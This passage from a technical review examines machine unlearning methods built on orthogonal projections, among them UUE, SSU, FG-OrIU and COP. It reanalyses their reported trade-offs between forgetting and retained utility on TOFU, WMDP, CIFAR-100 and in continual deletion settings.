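Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert a small matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind O-LoRA and ILU.) The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing. Their method, UUE, computes a change E to this matrix that responds only to directions in which retain activations are very weak. Few directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so they include every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold. N is the projector onto the "near-null" space that these directions span.

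To choose the edit, Wang and colleagues look for a small addition to each forget activation h that makes the original answer more likely. The sum of the two is a. They then push the matrix's output towards the opposite point, −a, by minimizing

Σ |h + Eh + a|² + κ‖E‖², with E = EN

where the sum runs over the forget activations. This too has an exact solution. For a single forget activation whose unprotected part has squared length s, the edit covers a share s/(s + κ) of the distance to the target. With κ = 0.1 that is 91% for s = 1, 50% for s = 0.1 and 9% for s = 0.01. If s is zero, no edit is possible. If s is small, a larger edit can compensate, but a larger edit also amplifies the weak retain activations that the threshold let through.

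On TOFU, the task was to make Phi-1.5 forget 1% of the authors. UUE lowered the similarity between the model's answers and the answers it was meant to forget from 0.953 to 0.318, below the retrained model's 0.438, and utility hardly changed. General knowledge declined more on WMDP. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, with MMLU limited to subjects close to biology and cybersecurity.

| Method | Hazardous questions, average | MMLU |
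|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| RMU | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| UUE | 35.4% | 48.7% |
| UUE, low-rank version | 34.5% | 49.3% |

UUE reduced general knowledge less than RMU did at the same level of forgetting, but still by 12 points. In the much larger Yi-34B, the loss was only 1.6 points, while accuracy on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 45.2%.

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced N with the identity matrix and left everything else unchanged. On TOFU, utility and the quality of answers about retained authors dropped substantially. Forget quality also dropped, presumably because a damaged model no longer resembles a retrained one. The projection clearly matters at these settings. But removing it also lets the edit grow much larger, and the researchers did not raise κ to compensate, so some of the damage may come from the edit's size instead of its direction.

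Varying the threshold had smaller effects. A lower threshold protects more directions.

| Eigenvalue threshold | Forget quality (p-value) | Similarity to forgotten answers | Utility | Similarity to retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.521 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.318 | 0.520 | 0.923 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.315 | 0.504 | 0.908 |

Utility also held up when Wang and colleagues moderately reduced the general text in the retain sample, and fell only when the sample became very small.

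### Better selectivity or a smaller edit

All of these methods have a setting that preserves more utility but weakens forgetting. In UUE the clearest trade-off comes from κ, which limits the size of the edit and is unrelated to orthogonality. Tightening an orthogonality constraint can have the same effect just by shrinking the edit. To be useful, the constraint should also reduce how much retained ability is lost per unit of forgetting.

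Ronchetti's results for Granite-4.2-3B allow a rough check. The last column divides the points lost on MMLU by the points lost on hazardous questions.

| Version | Harmless activation protected | Hazardous questions | MMLU | MMLU points lost per hazardous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 38.4% | 52.4% | |
| LoRA with projection | 90% | 28.5% | 32.4% | 2.0 |
| | 95% | 28.1% | 32.3% | 2.0 |
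| | 99% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 1.8 |
| Training-free version | 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| | 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 1.6 |
| | 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 1.9 |

Protecting 99% instead of 90% saved about 11 to 13 points on MMLU, but the price of forgetting stayed at roughly two MMLU points per hazardous point. For this model, the stronger constraint mostly made the edit weaker. (In the training-free version the threshold also sets how many hazardous directions the edit removes, so that comparison is less clean.)

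Unmerge's leakage penalty passed a stricter test, since it improved the balance even when each version used its best edit strength. REGLU's penalty also improved forgetting among models that met the same utility requirement, though by less. So a constraint based on retain activations can make forgetting more selective, particularly if the unconstrained edit would use many shared directions. It is less likely to help if the forget data have few directions of their own, as with random images.

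None of these ablations tests whether a later retain update would bring the forgotten behaviour back. The nearest experiment is Ronchetti's relearning test, which continued training Qwen3.5-4B on hazardous texts for 100 steps. The model regained half of its lost accuracy on the cybersecurity questions within 30 steps without the projection, but none with it. However, the projected module had lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, so there was little accuracy to recover.

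## 2026: what orthogonality costs when data are related or requests accumulate

An orthogonality constraint has the greatest drawbacks when it removes a large part of the update. This happens when the forget data closely resemble data the model should keep. It can also happen as deletion requests accumulate, because each request can add directions that later updates must avoid. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine these situations, most of them using image classifiers.

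### Forgetting one class while keeping its closest relatives

Unmerge failed when it had to forget half of a class's images and keep the other half. Cheng, Li and colleagues study a less extreme case in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026). They trained a ResNet-18 to sort the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups, such as fish or insects, and then made it forget aquarium fish. The model had to keep recognizing the four other kinds of fish and the 95 unrelated classes, and they report its accuracy on these two sets separately.

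Their method has two stages:

1. Raise the loss on aquarium fish while holding the average loss on the 95 unrelated classes at its original level. This stage ignores the four related classes.
2. Train on the related classes, after removing from their gradient everything that lies along the gradients of the forget loss and of the unrelated classes' loss.

Only the second stage uses a projection. The first constrains the loss on the unrelated classes, with a weight that adjusts automatically whenever that loss drifts from its target. The table shows accuracy in percent.

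| Version | Aquarium fish, training images | Aquarium fish, test images | Related fish, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99 | 90.00 | 80.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 76.67 | 62.33 | 77.83 |
| GDR-GMA | 4.87 | 8.67 | 22.33 |
| Stage 1, constraining unrelated classes only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stage 1, constraining all retained classes | 7.13 | 5.00 | 72.75 |
| Both stages, ordinary projection | 18.87 | 14.33 | 87.00 |
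| Both stages, full method | 0.00 | 2.33 | 78.17 |

When the constraint covered the related classes from the start, accuracy on aquarium fish rose from 0% to 7.13% on training images and 5.00% on test images. (This follows the paper's text; its table attaches the results to the opposite labels.) Cheng and colleagues call separating the two stages crucial, but combining them did only modest harm. The combined version still removed 93% of the original accuracy on the training images, and it scored higher than the full method on unrelated test images (84.08% against 81.10%). This ablation shows that related data make forgetting harder, but it cannot show how much harm orthogonality does, because stage 1 does not use it.

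Stage 2 comes closer to the question Xie and colleagues asked, because it adds a retain update after the forgetting and keeps that update orthogonal to the forget gradient. With the ordinary projection, the retain update still undid 19% of the forgetting on training images and 16% on test images, because the projection preserves only the average loss on the forget set. For example, if two images of aquarium fish each have a loss of 5, the model gets both wrong, since with 20 groups a correct prediction has a loss of at most ln 20, or about 3. If training on other fish then changes the losses to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now gets one right.

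The full method therefore also protects the spread of the losses. It sorts the losses on the forget images before and after the change, compares them pair by pair, and takes the root mean square of the differences. In the example this distance is 4.9, so the projection now blocks a change that protecting only the average would have allowed. With this addition, stage 2 undid none of the forgetting on training images and 3% on test images. The addition also lowered accuracy on the related fish from 87.00% to 78.17%.

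Projection thus helped preserve forgetting in this image classifier only when it protected more than an average. The size of its contribution is uncertain because no run repeats stage 2 without projection. The target also goes beyond the usual definition of unlearning, because a model retrained without aquarium fish still recognized 38.4% of them as fish.

The advantage of the full method depended on the model. With a pretrained vision transformer on the same task, SCRUB did nearly as well. SCRUB is an older method that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set and uses no projection. It left 3.00% accuracy on test images of aquarium fish and 89.58% on the related fish, compared with 0.67% and 89.50% for the full method.

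In one experiment on text, Cheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model used here only to classify sentences as toxic or normal, on data that mislabelled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. The model had to unlearn those labels while still accepting harmless sentences about the same people. Their method reduced the share of toxic test sentences that the model called normal from 78.1% to 14.3%, but accuracy on the harmless ones also fell, from 95.5% to 85.9%. GDR-GMA reached 19.8% and 83.9%, with standard deviations of about 5 points, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. These results show that the entanglement problem occurs in text, but a classifier with two possible answers is weak evidence about models that have to forget facts and still write fluently.

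### When one step cannot improve both losses

Projecting away a conflict between the forget and retain gradients slows forgetting. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyse training that adds the two gradients without projection. They use singular value decomposition to split a layer's combined gradient into components, then compare the forget and retain gradients along each component's input direction.

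Their main result is that when the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly on a component, a step along it that improves one loss makes the other worse. Let F and R be the output changes that the two gradients specify for the component's input direction. The result holds when the cosine between F and R is below −(length of the shorter)/(length of the longer). The proof assumes that both losses are smooth, the step is small, and the update uses one component at a time.

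For example, let F = (4, 0) and R = (−2, 1) in a layer with one input and two outputs. Their cosine is −0.89, which is below the threshold of −2.24/4 = −0.56, so the condition holds. The combined gradient is (2, 1), and the table shows the effect of updates with a step size of 0.01.

| Step | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Down the combined gradient, −0.01 · (2, 1) | −0.08 | +0.03 |
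| The reverse, +0.01 · (2, 1) | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Another direction, −0.01 · (1, 3) | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, shows that a step in another direction improves both losses, so the conflict comes from the chosen component. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients are not exactly opposite.

Bai and colleagues also show that components with small singular values tend to be the conflicted ones. If F and R are long but their sum is short, they must largely cancel. For instance, if the length of their sum is at most half of their two lengths added together, their cosine is at most −0.5. The paper also shows that conflicted components rank below well-aligned ones if each gradient is about equally strong in all the directions concerned. Their method, SSU, therefore discards the weakest 30% of components at each step and does not impose orthogonality.

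However, a weak component is not always harmful. If F = (1, 0.2) and R = (−1, 0.2), the cosine is −0.92, but the combined gradient (0, 0.4) lowers both losses. When F and R have the same length, as they do here, the threshold in the main result is −1, so the result never applies. SSU may then discard a step that would help both objectives.

The experiments do not clearly support the idea that discarding these components protects retained abilities. The researchers added SSU to SalUn, which trains only selected weights, and used the combination to make a ResNet-18 forget randomly chosen images. The average gap is the unlearned model's distance from a retrained model, averaged over four measures.

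| Forget set | Method | Accuracy on forget images | Accuracy on test images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of CIFAR-10 | Retrained model | 91.1% | 90.7% | 0 |
| | SalUn | 96.0% | 91.3% | 3.91 |
| | SalUn with SSU | 93.1% | 89.4% | 3.21 |
| 10% of Tiny ImageNet | Retrained model | 59.4% | 59.9% | 0 |
| | SalUn | 74.1% | 53.3% | 7.40 |
| | SalUn with SSU | 56.5% | 51.3% | 5.35 |

In both cases SSU brought forgetting closer to the target and lowered test accuracy by about two points. With Llama2-7B on TOFU, it improved the forgetting score in all six comparisons and utility in four, mostly by small amounts. So discarding weak components helped forgetting more reliably than utility, in image classifiers and in one language model. The method never computes the two gradients separately, so it is still unknown whether the discarded components were in conflict.

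### How successive requests use up directions

Developers may have to process deletion requests over months or years. A common design gives each request its own update and keeps that update orthogonal to all earlier ones. A layer with d inputs has only d independent input directions, so if each request uses r of them, none remain after d/r requests.

Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, tested this design on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-100. For each request to forget one class, they trained a rank-4 forget module on that class and subtracted it. They changed only the final layer, which has 64 inputs. During training, a projection kept each module away from the main input directions of all earlier modules.

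They compared this with subtracting unconstrained modules and with a router, a small network that sets each module's strength for each image. The table shows accuracy in percent with all modules at full weight. The original model scored 60.39%.

| Requests | Retain, unconstrained | Forget, unconstrained | Retain, projected | Forget, projected | Forget, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.78 | 0.00 | 58.02 | 33.80 | 51.20 |
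| 10 | 37.58 | 1.20 | 57.19 | 48.40 | 57.00 |
| 20 | 25.19 | 0.25 | 58.23 | 48.00 | 55.00 |
| 30 | 12.74 | 0.77 | 58.06 | 53.83 | 59.10 |

After 30 requests, retain accuracy stayed near 58% in the projected version but fell to 12.74% in the unconstrained one. However, the projected model still recognized about 54% of the images it was meant to forget, which does not support the abstract's description of "strong unlearning efficacy".

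The router is a rough baseline for measuring forgetting, because it barely suppresses the modules' target classes and its forget accuracy is probably close to the original. Compared with the router, the projected modules lowered forget accuracy by an average of 17.4 points over 5 classes, 8.6 over 10, 7.0 over 20 and 5.3 over 30. Multiplying by the number of classes gives totals of 87, 86, 140 and 158 points. Going from 5 requests to 10 did not increase the total, and going from 5 to 30 less than doubled it.

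Running out of free directions cannot alone explain this. Each module has rank 4, so it would take sixteen to fill all 64 directions, and at least 44 were still free after five requests. (The paper reports that the free space stops shrinking at about 23 dimensions around the sixteenth request, but does not explain why any remained.) More likely, the classes share directions. The inputs to this layer are averages of non-negative numbers, so the cosine between the inputs for any two classes is at least zero and usually well above it. The first few modules may have taken the directions that all classes use most, leaving later modules with weak ones.

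A weaker unconstrained edit would also have worked better for a short series. Five unconstrained modules at half weight left forget accuracy at 5.60% and retain accuracy at 56.23%. With the projected modules at full weight, retain accuracy was 1.8 points higher, but forget accuracy was 28 points higher. In this classifier, orthogonality helped utility but badly weakened forgetting.

The numbers do not transfer directly to language models, where a layer with 4,096 inputs would have room for 1,024 mutually orthogonal modules of rank 4. But forgetting weakened here long before the unused directions ran out, and language data also share many directions, so a wider layer may not prevent the same decline.

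### FG-OrIU: steering updates into the forget directions

Successive unlearning requests need not use up the available directions if later updates can reuse them. *FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) builds one subspace from the features of all classes forgotten so far and another from the features of the remaining classes. With each request, the forget subspace grows and the remaining subspace shrinks. The method steers new updates into the forget subspace and away from the remaining one, rather than keeping them out of the old forget directions.

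It trains LoRA modules in every layer of a vision transformer under four constraints. One feature loss pushes the features of forget images out of their original subspace, and another keeps the features of retained images inside theirs. One gradient projection then confines the update to the forget directions, and a second removes any component along the retained directions.

The printed formula does not quite do this, because it computes both projections from the original gradient and subtracts both results. Suppose the forget direction is (1, 0), the retained direction is (0, 1) and the gradient is (3, 2). Confining the gradient to the forget direction gives (3, 0), which has no retained component. Subtracting the original retained component, (0, 2), then gives (3, −2), which reverses that component instead of removing it. Applying the projections one after the other would give (3, 0),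 and the code may apply them that way.

The ablation used a face recognition model that had to forget 20 of 100 people in each request. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Version | Retained people, request 1 | Retained people, request 2 | Newly forgotten, request 2 | Forgotten earlier, request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four constraints | 74.25 | 75.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No feature loss on forget images | 73.01 | 76.24 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
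| No projection onto forget directions | 73.92 | 76.58 | 4.37 | 0.82 |
| No feature loss on retained images | 73.92 | 74.98 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| No projection away from retained directions | 71.45 | 73.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The projection away from retained directions improved retained accuracy by 2.8 points after the first request and 1.5 after the second. The projection onto forget directions prevented a small failure to forget, but lowered retained accuracy by about one point after the second request. Orthogonality therefore helped both forgetting and utility, but the gains were small and had no error bars.

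Knowledge removed by earlier requests seldom returned in this setting. After four requests, accuracy on the people from earlier requests was 0.05% for SCRUB and 0% for FG-OrIU. The methods differed more in retained accuracy, which was 71.7% for SCRUB and 80.5% for FG-OrIU.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge was still in the features by freezing each unlearned model and training a new final layer on all 100 people. Other methods regained 15% to 70% of their original accuracy on the forgotten people, whereas FG-OrIU regained almost none. This is better evidence of lasting forgetting than zero accuracy alone, but the test does not separate the effect of the feature losses from that of the gradient projections.

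Directions did not run short either. In the first request, 20 people took up at most 55 of the 768 feature directions in any layer. By the fourth request, a total of 80 people took up at most 71. Later requests mostly reused directions from earlier ones, which FG-OrIU permits. Applied to the same features, the design of Rahulamathavan and colleagues would have to avoid the directions required for each new request.

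### COP: protecting earlier deletions in language models

The main evidence on successive requests in language models comes from Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. Their method, COP, records the inputs that each layer receives from a forget set once the model has forgotten it. During later requests, it keeps the layer's response to those inputs fixed with a projection on the input side, as Ronchetti does for harmless questions. If P projects onto the recorded directions and G is the layer's gradient, the update uses

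G̃ = G(I − P)

COP projects both the forget and retain gradients. A later retain step therefore cannot restore previously deleted knowledge through these inputs, and a later forget step cannot push the deletion further and damage other abilities.

This comes close to the condition that does prevent undoing, because it depends on the inputs that forget examples produce rather than on another module's directions. Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on an earlier forget example stays exactly the same, for steps of any size, if every trained weight belongs to a projected linear layer, the projection applies to the final update, and the recorded directions cover all the example's inputs. Their experiments relax all three conditions. For instance, the AdamW optimizer rescales the gradient after the projection, as in GU. COP also does not stop the retain gradient from undoing the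 current request.

They tested COP on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, in series of five requests. Each request covered two invented authors on TOFU, or four real people on RWKU, a benchmark about people the model knows from pretraining. They measured exact memorization over all requests so far, which is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens.

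After five requests, utility was higher with COP than without it in all 12 comparisons, each of which held the unlearning objective fixed. Memorization was also higher in 10 of the 12, which means weaker forgetting. The two exceptions both used NPO, and in both, the version with COP had already forgotten more after the first request, when there was nothing yet to protect. The researchers tuned the versions with and without COP separately, so this early difference must come from other settings. The table lists the eight pairs that started out almost equal.

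| Test | Unlearning objective | Memorization, without → with COP | Utility, without → with COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1 billion | Gradient ascent | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.159 → 0.461 |
| | SimNPO | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.463 → 0.517 |
| TOFU, 3 billion | Gradient ascent | 0.12 → 0.71 | 0.224 → 0.566 |
| | SimNPO | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.554 → 0.600 |
| | Training to refuse | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.056 → 0.477 |
| RWKU, 3 billion | Gradient ascent | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.366 → 0.485 |
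| | SimNPO | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.620 → 0.720 |
| | Training to refuse | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.559 → 0.569 |

Much of the apparent forgetting without COP came from models that had broken down. One had a utility of 0.056, compared with 0.667 for the original model. The SimNPO results allow a fairer comparison because the model still worked without COP. There, COP raised utility by 0.05 to 0.10 and slightly weakened forgetting. On these language models, orthogonality clearly improved utility but did not improve forgetting.

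The results give little sign that later requests reversed earlier unlearning, which COP was partly designed to prevent. In all 12 runs without COP, average memorization across all requests so far was lower after the fifth request than after the first. These averages include the newest request, so they could hide a partial return of memorization for older requests, but the visible problem was growing damage to utility.

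ALKN, an earlier method that encourages each request to modify different weights, did not solve that problem. In the same experiments, the smaller model's utility on TOFU fell from 0.599 to 0.004 with ALKN. Belieni and colleagues attribute such failures to every input passing through the whole network, so changes to separate weights can still affect the same behaviour.

COP also has limited capacity. Suppose a layer has one recorded direction, (1, 0), and a new forget example produces the input (0.8, 0.6). The update can act only through the second coordinate, so it keeps 0.6², or 36%, of its first-order effect on the layer's output for that example. If the new input were (1, 0), the update could not change the layer's response to it at all, however many other directions were free.

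In the main experiments, each request could add up to 256 directions per layer. Many layers of the smaller Llama model have 2,048 inputs, and therefore 2,048 independent directions, so four requests could use half of them and eight could use them all. A limit of 16 directions per request would allow 128 requests. But when the researchers varied the limit between 16 and 256, smaller limits gave lower final utility, while the strength of forgetting hardly changed. They ran each setting once and stopped after five requests, before any layer could have run out of directions.
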